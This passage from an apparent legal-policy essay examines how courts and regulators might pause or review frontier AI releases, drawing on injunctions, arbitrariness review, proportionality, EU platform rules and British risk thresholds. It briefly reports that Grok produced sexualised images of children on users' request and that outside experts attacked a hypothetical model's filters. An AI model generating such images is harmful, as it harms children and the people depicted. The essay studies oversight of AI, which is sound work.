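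Judges also leave complicated policy to legislatures and agencies. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked the federal courts to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had scientists and procedures that judges lacked. California courts can decline a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them set complex economic policy. The five developers will surely ask the court to do so, and can add that California's 2025 law on frontier models doesn't ban any model.

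The argument that judges should defer to experts is weaker for AI than it was for power stations. The states that lost their 2011 case over power-station emissions could still ask the Environmental Protection Agency to act, and sue if it refused. No American agency has a comparable duty to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. A judge who leaves the question to experts therefore leaves it to those who work for the company that wants to release the model. Still, a judge has no obvious basis for deciding how capable AI should become, and an order to freeze the whole industry would be hard to write or supervise. Judges could more easily defend an order to hold back one model until specified tests are done.

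Developers can also invoke free speech. American courts are extremely reluctant to stop publication in advance, and some have treated computer code as speech. Florida's request to change how ChatGPT talks is the most vulnerable to this objection, because a judge would be dictating a chatbot's words. A ban on training a model without safeguards is less vulnerable because it mostly restricts conduct, and a ban on publishing a model's weights falls somewhere in between. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order concerned what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights that help people write attack code.

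A judge has also blocked speech because of a catastrophic risk. In 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge granted the order because he thought that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom for a while, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. The order could bind only one publisher, so it could not stop others from releasing the information. A court that blocks one open model faces the same difficulty if a comparable one is already online.

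### The suit against slowing down

In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down AI development together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also face the San Francisco suit, which accuses them of developing AI too fast, and SpaceX faces that suit through its AI subsidiaries.

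The users will first have to prove an agreement. Executives who each say publicly that the industry should slow down have not necessarily agreed on anything, and courts generally won't infer a conspiracy just because competitors behave alike. But if the companies did agree, a safety defence will be difficult. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

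A developer may pause alone without breaking competition law, and its directors would be safe from shareholder claims too. If it pauses by agreement with its rivals, it may have to defend the agreement without citing the benefit to the public. A joint pause would help most, because rivals would pause too, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since competition law generally doesn't punish petitioning the government. A court order that applied to all of them would also solve the problem, because each would be obeying the court rather than an agreement with its competitors.

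### Letting an attorney general ask

In an October 15 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic proposed letting courts pause risky AI models. Newsom had set up a working group in September on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Under the proposal, independent evaluators would report risks to the state attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would give the Commerce Department a similar role.

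In its own recommendations to Newsom, sent on October 20, OpenAI supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models and having auditors work inside AI companies, but it did not recommend court orders to block risky models. So the two companies agree that outsiders should see the evidence but disagree about whether outsiders should be able to act on it. A company can ignore an auditor's warning with some damage to its reputation, but it has to obey a court order.

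Anthropic's proposal would remove several of the obstacles. A statute could give the attorney general standing, she could use evaluators' reports to judge when a case was ripe, and the legislature would have made clear that it wanted judges to decide. The proposal would also cover internal use, which outsiders otherwise learn about late or never. Anthropic may benefit commercially from a law that can stop careless rivals, but the same law would bind Anthropic, which would have little reason to propose it if it expected to be the main target.

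Relying on one official is the weak point. Attorneys general are elected in most states, and one might go after an unpopular company or spare a large local employer. Requiring an independent report first guards against unfounded cases, but not against an official who receives an alarming report and does not go to court. The federal waste law of 1976, as amended, lets citizens as well as the government sue over a dangerous site. An AI law could similarly let the evaluators apply to the court if the attorney general hadn't acted within, say, ten days.

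### What a judge could decide on

"A near-term risk of catastrophic harm" has no set threshold for how large the risk must be. If the law doesn't set one, judges will probably apply the ordinary test for injunctions, and the choice of test would largely decide the case.

| What the judge asks | Result for the invented release |
|---|---|
| Is a disaster likely? | No order, because the risk is 1 in 500 |
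| Would a wrong refusal cost more than a wrong order, allowing for who will probably win? | An order if the attorney general's chance of winning is above 1 in 3 |
| May the release present an "imminent and substantial endangerment"? | Possibly an order, if 1 in 500 counts as substantial for a loss this large |
| Is the risk above a limit in the statute, such as 1 in 1,000? | An order, if the judge accepts the estimate |

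The wording about endangerment comes from the same waste law. Courts have read "may" to mean that the government needn't prove that harm is probable, and "imminent" to describe the danger rather than the injury, which could be years away. This wording would suit AI better than the ordinary test. A numerical limit would turn the hearing into a dispute over a number that nobody can establish, even though it looks stricter and clearer.

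The burden of proof would matter more than the number. The attorney general could first use the evaluators' report to show that the model has a dangerous capability. The developer, which has the rest of the evidence, would then have to show that its safeguards work. It could offer results from people who had tried to bypass them, or show that an equally dangerous model was already available. If the developer had called the model dangerous under its own safety framework, the judge wouldn't need to decide whether it was. But, as with Astra, that would give developers a reason to avoid such findings.

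Courts have acted on uncertain evidence of harm before. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, and the government argued that fibres in it could cause cancer in people who drank the water. The trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately. A federal appeals court found that nobody could show harm was more likely than not, but that the risk was serious enough to justify an order. It let the plant stay open and gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. A judge could similarly forbid only the general release of a model, and let the developer keep testing it or supply it to a few approved customers.

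A court has also stopped a release because nobody had properly examined the danger. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from spraying genetically altered bacteria on potato plants, in what would have been among the first outdoor releases of an engineered organism. An appeals court agreed the next year. Both courts held that the National Institutes of Health, which had approved the experiment, hadn't considered its environmental effects as carefully as federal law required. Neither found that the bacteria were dangerous. The scientists did the experiment in 1987, after further review. Whether a risk has been adequately studied is far easier for a court to judge than whether an AI model is safe, but the courts could rule on that question here only because a public agency had approved the release and had a legal duty to study it first.

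A hearing on an AI model would have to be quick and partly secret. A developer weeks from release will say that each day of delay costs it money (about $11m for the invented firm), and details of how a model helps with a biological weapon can't go into a public file. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, although they seldom do, and could hear the most dangerous evidence in private. A first order blocking release for a short time, perhaps two weeks, would give those experts time to read the test results. The order should lapse unless the attorney general returns with evidence, because otherwise it could long outlast the reason for it.

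## What would it mean to ask whether a firm's decision was arbitrary?

The judges who blocked the engineered bacteria in 1984 asked whether a public agency had studied the danger properly, not whether the bacteria were safe. American courts routinely review federal agencies' decisions this way. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", so lawyers call it arbitrariness review. The Act doesn't cover private companies, so a firm's decision to deploy AI doesn't face this test, though a regulator's order overruling the firm would. A legislature could extend the test to firms. It is the best-developed method courts have for checking a technical decision without making it themselves.

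### Seatbelts and airbags

The usual statement of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal road safety agency ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It thought the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency decided the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1bn, and cancelled it.

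Insurers sued and won. The Supreme Court said that judges must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
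- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expertise or a difference of opinion

The agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts didn't work, it could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but it never discussed that option in its explanation. All nine justices agreed on this, and five also thought the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. They accepted its doubts about surveys in which people used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones. But an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, and the agency hadn't considered how much that might help people who wear belts only sometimes.

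The agency's lawyers also argued that it could cancel the rule because it was uncertain whether the rule would work. The Court accepted that agencies often have to act on incomplete data, but held that reciting "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. An agency has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it acted before looking for more. The invented firm would likewise be asked why it chose not to test for three more months.

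An agency that reverses a policy must also explain the change, although the Court said in 2009 that the new policy needn't be better than the old one. If this rule applied to AI developers, a firm could loosen its safety framework only if it admitted doing so and gave a good reason, so it couldn't quietly raise a threshold. Anthropic did both when it dropped its commitment on acceptable risk in February 2026.

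### Reasons given at the time

In court, the agency's defenders gave several reasons for not requiring airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency hadn't relied on them when it made its decision.

This rule is named after two cases involving the Chenery family, who helped to run a utility company and bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other investors could. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected that decision because the earlier court rulings the commission had relied on didn't support it. The commission then made the same decision based on its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.

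An agency that loses can therefore often repeat its decision with better reasons. Judges usually send the decision back to the agency and normally cancel it in the meantime, but they sometimes leave it in force if cancelling it would be too disruptive. Sometimes an agency changes its decision. After losing the State Farm case, the road safety agency issued a new rule in 1984 that phased in automatic protection.

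The Chenery rule would stop a firm from defending a decision to deploy AI with reasons it worked out after someone sued, and it would help limit hindsight bias. But an injunction or an order sending the decision back to the firm would come too late if the firm had already published the model's weights.

### The British version

In the classic British case, decided in 1947, the council in the town of Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15, and the owners sued. The Court of Appeal ruled against the owners. It said that judges could intervene if a council ignored something it had to consider, took account of something irrelevant, or made a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable council could have made it.

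The first two grounds closely resemble the American test, but the third is very hard to prove. Public bodies in England also have no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one, and judges insist on reasons where fairness requires it. A British judge may therefore have less to examine than an American one. But since an asylum case in 1987, British courts have looked more closely at decisions that put lives at risk. They would probably do the same for a decision to deploy a dangerous model.

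### How strict the test is

American judges apply the same test for arbitrariness very differently from case to case. Eighteen days before the State Farm ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the officials who license power stations to assume that no radioactive material would escape from permanent underground waste stores. Nobody had built one, and the United States still has none for used fuel from its power stations. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption, reasoning that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere to compensate for it.

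The Supreme Court was much more demanding in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a single plan to cut ozone pollution in 23 states, and it chose controls that would be cost-effective if all of them took part. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out, and courts later suspended the agency's authority to impose the plan on 12 of them. The agency replied only that the plan would continue unchanged in the remaining states. The Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that there might be an explanation, but "it does not appear in the final rule", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024).

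The four dissenters thought the agency's method probably didn't depend on how many states took part. Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, objects that the case depended on one indirect reference in a public comment. The majority also confused nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in the opinion as first published. This shows that judges who review technical reasons closely can get the details wrong.

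In 2025 the Court became more lenient again, at least on environmental reviews. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Its environmental statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. All eight participating justices ruled for the railway. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) reports that the majority told judges not to "micromanage" agencies' choices about what to analyse if those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report that lower courts have since given the government more deference in environmental cases.

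In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a 40-year-old doctrine that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But it noted that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 still requires judges to review agencies' policymaking and factual findings deferentially.

It therefore matters whether a judge treats a question as one of law or one of judgment. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), points out that the Court could have decided for itself how "detailed" the law required an environmental statement to be, but left that mostly to the agency with only a few sentences of explanation. If a statute banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, a judge might decide independently whether a 1 in 500 risk is unreasonable, or might treat that as part of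 the developer's technical judgment. The legislature should specify which approach it wants.

The comment also cites Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein's study of cases involving the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, in which judges upheld about 64% of the decisions they reviewed for arbitrariness. Those agencies had to give written reasons knowing that a court might overturn their decisions, which is more pressure than Delaware's courts put on directors.

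### Two records for the invented release

Suppose a statute applied this test to the invented firm and required the firm to consider the harm its model could do to outsiders. The firm could release the same model with either of these records.

| What the reviewer looks for | A record that would fail | A record that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the risk | "Some uncertainty remains, but we consider the risk acceptable." | A best estimate of 1 in 500, a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the tests behind both |
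| The harm to outsiders | Nothing | Up to $2 trillion, of which the firm could pay $500bn |
| The alternatives | Nothing | Three more months of testing, or a release to selected customers, which would exclude most of the people who would benefit |
| The reason for not waiting | "Competition makes this release urgent." | Test results for a rival's model, due within weeks, that is about as dangerous |
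| Disagreement | "The committee approved the release unanimously." | Two evaluators put the risk at 1 in 100, and the firm explains why it disagreed |

In the failing record, the firm relies on uncertainty, as the road safety agency did, and doesn't mention the obvious alternative. That record might still protect the directors in Delaware, where the Disney board won its case after relying on a summary and a one-hour meeting.

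To pass review, the firm's record has to support its conclusion with evidence. If there is an even chance that criminals could use the rival's model instead, testing saves society only $1bn on average and costs the firm and its users $2bn. On those figures, it is rational to release now if the risk is below 1 in 250. Two evaluators estimated the risk at 1 in 100, and testing would save $5bn if they were right, so their estimate is an important aspect of the problem. The firm could answer that the evaluators tested the model with its filters off, and that outside experts who attacked the filters for six weeks got through only twice, after which the firm fixed both gaps. A reviewer would have to accept this answer even if they would have waited.

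The record would stop supporting the release if the firm later let large customers turn the filters off. The firm's estimate would then depend on an assumption that was no longer true, much like the EPA's assumption that all 23 states would take part.

If someone challenged the failing record, the firm's lawyers could draft a record like the passing one within days. The Chenery rule would prevent them from using it to defend the original decision, but the firm could adopt it as the basis for a new decision and release the model. It could do so honestly only if it had the evidence, so without test results for the rival's model, it would have to get some, drop the argument or wait.

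### Who chooses the relevant factors?

A judge can ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors because a statute usually identifies them. The 1966 car safety law told the road safety agency to consider the available data, whether a standard was practicable, and how far it would improve safety. Usually no law identifies the factors a company must consider when deciding whether to release a product, so the invented firm could say that the relevant factors were revenue and market share and that it had considered both.

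A firm's safety framework might supply other factors for it to consider, but the firm wrote the framework and can change it. When a statute doesn't specify the factors, British courts mostly let public bodies choose their own, but the bodies can't ignore something so obviously important that leaving it out would be irrational. If courts applied this test to firms, the chance of a catastrophe would surely count, but judges would have to decide case by case what else did.

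It would be better for the legislature to list the factors. For AI, the list should include at least harm to people outside the firm, the cost of delay to users, the available alternatives and foreseeable misuse. Misuse needs explicit mention because the Court held in *Seven County* that the railway board didn't have to analyse oil projects that other people might build later, even if it could foresee them. Without clear wording, an AI firm could argue that it didn't have to consider cyberattacks by its users because those are also other people's actions. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

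The legislature would also have to decide whether a firm may count its own profits as a benefit of the release. If it may, the record should show profits separately from the benefits to users, so that a reviewer can see whether the release would make sense without the profits.

### Does a private firm owe anyone reasons?

Agencies use public power, so they have to explain their decisions. They publish proposals, invite comments and answer the important ones. A company uses its own money and property, and normally doesn't have to explain to outsiders why it launched a product. A US law requiring it to do so could also face a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

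But a firm that exposes millions of strangers to a risk of catastrophe is not making a purely private decision, and courts already apply similar tests to some private decisions. American employers and insurers that run workplace benefit plans must give written reasons for refusing a claim. If the plan gives them discretion, judges ask only whether the refusal was arbitrary. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court applied much of the Wednesbury test to BP, which had refused to pay death benefits to the widow of an engineer who disappeared from one of its ships, because it concluded that he had killed himself. The judges ruled by three to two that BP hadn't properly considered how unlikely suicide was. Stein cites research that traces even American judicial review to English rules on the ordinances that corporations made.

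In each modern example, the company had a contract or a plan with the person affected, but most people whom an AI model might hurt have neither. A statute would therefore have to create a duty to give reasons, like the one the EU's code of practice creates for developers that sign it. The firm could give its reasons to a regulator in confidence, which would keep dangerous details secret and probably reduce the free-speech problem.

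Private firms should get less deference than agencies, even under the same test. Judges defer to the nuclear commission partly because Congress gave it the job and it doesn't earn money from power stations. An AI developer has comparable expertise but profits from the release. If judges deferred to it as they did to the commission in *Baltimore Gas*, they would look least closely at the predictions that are hardest to check, which are also the easiest for a firm to bias in its own favour. The law on benefit plans suggests a compromise. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that when an insurer both decides and pays claims, judges should weigh that conflict of interest as one factor in deciding whether a refusal was arbitrary. A reviewer could likewise accept an AI firm's test results fairly readily but ask for outside confirmation of any prediction on which the release depends.

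### Paperwork and delay

Environmental review shows what can go wrong when people have to write reasons for judges. Austin Lawyer's *Federal Permitting and the Judicial Acorn* explains that agencies worried about lawsuits produce sprawling reviews that can take four years or more. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". An AI firm under the same pressure might bury the few important pages among thousands of others, and a model could be obsolete before the firm finished the paperwork.

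Some of this is avoidable. The environmental law covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), but fewer than 1% of them need a full statement. An AI law could similarly require a record only for models with specified dangerous capabilities. Page limits are less reliable. In 2023 Congress capped most environmental statements at 150 pages but didn't count appendices. The railway's main report was about 600 pages, and supporting material and replies to comments made up the other 3,000.

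The length of the delay would also depend on the remedy. If a court paused the release for two weeks while the invented firm wrote proper reasons, the firm would lose about $150m, compared with $1bn for three more months of testing. To keep challengers from exploiting every gap in a firm's reasons, the court could send a decision back only for an omission that might have changed it. Similarly, under *Seven County*, a flawed environmental impact statement needn't stop a project unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study. But judges shouldn't take a firm's word that it would have released the model anyway, because any firm would have an incentive to say so.

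A good record could also hurt the firm that wrote it, since Viscusi's mock jurors tended to punish companies for this kind of cost calculation. The statute could bar plaintiffs from using the calculation to seek punitive damages but let them use the test results to prove what the firm knew.

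## What would proportionality require of a firm that deploys AI?

Arbitrariness review tests a firm's reasons for a release, so a release can pass it and still expose strangers to more danger than its benefits justify. Judges who apply proportionality also consider how a decision affects people. Courts in Germany, Britain, Canada and the European Union use the test mainly to protect people and companies from the state, so its most direct use in AI would be to limit a regulator who blocks a release. But a legislature could also apply the test to firms, requiring them to justify a release to the people it puts at risk.

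### The four steps

Proportionality grew out of 19th-century rulings by Prussian judges, who limited the police to measures they needed to avert a danger. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court built on this in 1958, when it ruled for a pharmacist whom Bavaria had refused a licence because his town already had a pharmacy. Bavaria argued that too much competition would tempt pharmacists to sell medicines carelessly. The court accepted that protecting public health was a good enough aim, but found that the state could pursue it in milder ways, such as stricter rules on how pharmacists sold medicines.

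The usual British statement of the test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had cut off a major Iranian commercial bank from Britain's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. One of the judges, Lord Reed, set out four questions to ask about any measure that limits someone's rights:

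- Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
- Necessity: could the government have done something less intrusive without giving up too much of the aim?
- Balance: does the measure's contribution to the aim outweigh the harm to the people it affects?

Lord Reed thought the Treasury's order was proportionate, but the bank won by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, called for "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence", as UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reports. Any international bank might unknowingly serve companies involved in weapons programmes, and the Treasury hadn't shown why it treated this bank more harshly than comparable ones. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes the conclusion that the order was "irrational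 in its incidence".

The table applies the steps to the invented firm in both directions.

| Step | A regulator makes the firm wait | The firm releases the model now |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is preventing a disaster important enough? | Is the firm offering something useful, or only trying to beat a rival? |
| Suitability | Will the order reduce the danger if a similar model is already available? | Will an immediate release achieve the firm's aim? |
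| Necessity | Would a release to selected customers be safe enough? | Could the firm achieve most of its aim after three more months of testing? |
| Balance | Is the danger avoided worth the cost to the firm and its users? | Are the benefits of releasing now worth the extra risk to outsiders? |
| Who must justify the decision | The regulator | The firm |

The outcome could depend on how the necessity step is worded. German courts ask whether a milder measure would have worked equally well. Waiting never works equally well for a firm that wants to sell now, so the hypothetical firm would pass that test, and the dispute would move to the balancing step. Under Lord Reed's version, the firm would have to argue that a delay costing 0.2% of its value compromised its aim too much, which is a much weaker position.

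### When a regulator blocks the release

*Bank Mellat* gives a firm a good argument against a regulator that stops its model while leaving an equally dangerous rival model on the market. The regulator would need evidence of a difference between the two, such as better safeguards on the rival model.

A challenge in the EU courts would be harder to win, because judges there apply proportionality leniently to complex technical decisions. In *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), a dispute over a medicine, the president of the European Court of Justice said that judges may not replace an authority's assessment of the facts with their own. They check that the authority got the facts and the law right, and otherwise intervene only if it made a "manifest error", misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

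The leading example is Pfizer's challenge to a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's governments, banned it and three similar additives because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only producer, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban while the case went on. The court's president refused because public health took priority over economic interests, according to the European Court of Justice's *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999).

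Pfizer lost the full case in September 2002. The court held that authorities may act before anyone has proved that a danger is real and serious, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If they reject their scientific committee's opinion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Another manufacturer lost the same day in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (Court of First Instance, 2002), although nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on banning its product.

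Under these rulings, a European regulator could probably make the invented firm wait, whether the regulator acted under the EU's AI Act or some later law. Estimates that range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are uncertain but not hypothetical, if test results support them. The firm's own estimate would get no special weight. Pfizer presumably knew more about virginiamycin than any official, but the court deferred to the Council, which had the legal power to decide.

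Two months after Pfizer lost, though, the same court overturned the European Commission's withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, mainly because the Commission had no power to order it. The judges added that a change in medical opinion about how to assess such drugs couldn't justify the withdrawal without new data. By that reasoning, a regulator that had cleared an AI model would need new evidence to block it later.

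### Platforms that must justify their safeguards

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The rules cover services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in August 2026. The duties start four months after designation, so they are only now beginning to apply to a frontier developer's main product.

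"Proportionate" means that a company's measures must be strong enough for the risk, but also that the Commission can't demand measures whose burden on the company or its users far outweighs their benefit.

The early decisions concerned online shopping. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese marketplace, €200m for its risk assessment alone. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about its industry, while testers who bought chargers on the site found that a very high percentage failed basic safety tests. The Commission didn't tell Temu what its assessment should conclude. In October it accepted the company's plan to redo the assessment, with an interim version due in four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European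 digital law* (2026).

AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, received a €550m fine in July 2026, in the first final decision to find a platform's safeguards inadequate. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) gives the reasons. The company had too few moderators for the number of listings. Dangerous goods stayed online for weeks after its systems had detected them, and shops that it had penalised kept trading. It also judged its moderation by a single indicator that didn't measure whether illegal products kept reappearing. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026), so EU judges may soon have to decide how much deference the Commission gets on such questions.

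The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces a preliminary finding, made on December 3, that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It suggests measures that might satisfy Meta's duty, including checks on who is paying for each advertisement, more training for reviewers and information sharing with banks. The Commission counted it against Meta that the risk had stayed largely the same through four annual risk assessments. Delaware's judges took the opposite view in a case against Boeing's directors, who had been told that a manufacturing problem was holding steady. The directors won because managers were still working on the problem.

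None of these cases required much weighing, because the measures plainly weren't working. The cases therefore give little guidance on a firm whose safeguards work fairly well but could be improved for $1bn.

The investigation of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, concerns something much closer to a decision to deploy AI. Users had asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Act requires a platform to assess a new function before deploying it if the function is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had done this, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

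Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A duty to take proportionate measures does little if a company can leave its riskiest product out of the assessment. Such a duty is also slow to enforce. The Grok case was still open in early December, and the AliExpress case had taken more than two years. A frontier model would usually be obsolete after that long.

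### Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule

British safety law puts a heavier burden on firms, an approach that began with *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner named Edwards died when part of an unsupported underground roadway gave way. The National Coal Board, which ran the mines, said it couldn't afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal ruled for Edwards's widow because the question was whether this particular roadway needed support, and the Board hadn't worked that out.

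Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must do this before any accident, so the calculation depends on what it could have known at the time. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), guidance for pipeline operators, quotes another passage saying that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

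The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended this approach to nearly every employer, and to people outside the workplace whom employers' activities put at risk. A firm must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that it exposed people to a risk, the firm has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. In a negligence claim, the burden of proof on that question falls on the person suing.

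A firm can break the law before anyone is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing passers-by to possible infection from badly maintained cooling towers. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says in its guidance that a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. ONR also disregards whether a firm can afford a precaution, so the invented firm couldn't rely on its limited wealth here the way it does when it calculates its expected losses.

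Inspectors can also stop an activity at once if they think it risks serious injury, without asking a judge to find that harm is likely. The firm can appeal to a tribunal, which may consider evidence that emerged after the order. Chevron got an order about corroded stairways on a North Sea platform overturned because later tests showed the metal was strong enough. An AI firm could similarly use new test results to get an order lifted.

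In 2007 the European Court of Justice rejected the European Commission's argument that even this rule was too lenient because EU law required employers to ensure safety whatever the cost.

### Tolerable risks and multipliers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, has published figures for how much risk is tolerable. They grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) issued them for nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applies similar limits more widely:

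| Yearly risk | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| A worker's chance of death is above 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable |
| A member of the public's chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable |
| Anyone's chance of death is below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |
| The chance of one accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

If a risk is intolerable, the firm normally has to reduce it or stop, whatever the cost. If it is broadly acceptable, HSE doesn't usually ask for more. Between those levels, the firm must keep adding precautions until the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

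These limits can lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Suppose the disaster in the invented example would kill 500,000 people, which accounts for the whole $2 trillion if each death counts as $4m, and that anyone in the world is equally likely to die. Releasing the model now gives each person a 1 in 8 million chance of death, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But the 1 in 500 chance of such a disaster is ten times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50, and even after three more months of testing it would be five times that limit. HSE wrote the limit with industrial sites in mind, so it doesn't fit a model release exactly. But a limit on the whole event suits AI much better than one on each person's risk, because a firm could meet the latter by spreading a catastrophe over more people.

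For risks in the middle range, gross disproportion works like a multiplier on the value of safety. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a precaution isn't worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for this factor. Its staff guidance explains that its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry. Those were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

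In the invented example, testing halves the risk *p* and costs the firm $1bn. With a multiplier of *m*, the firm must wait if *m* × (*p*/2) × $2 trillion is at least $1bn, that is, if *p* is at least 1 in (1,000 × *m*). HSE tells firms to count only their own costs, so users' losses from waiting wouldn't count. The last column shows the effect of adding $1bn for those losses.

| Multiplier | The firm must wait if the risk is at least | If users' losses count too |
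|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The top row is the Hand formula from negligence law. If the risk were 1 in 500, the firm would have to wait under every row.

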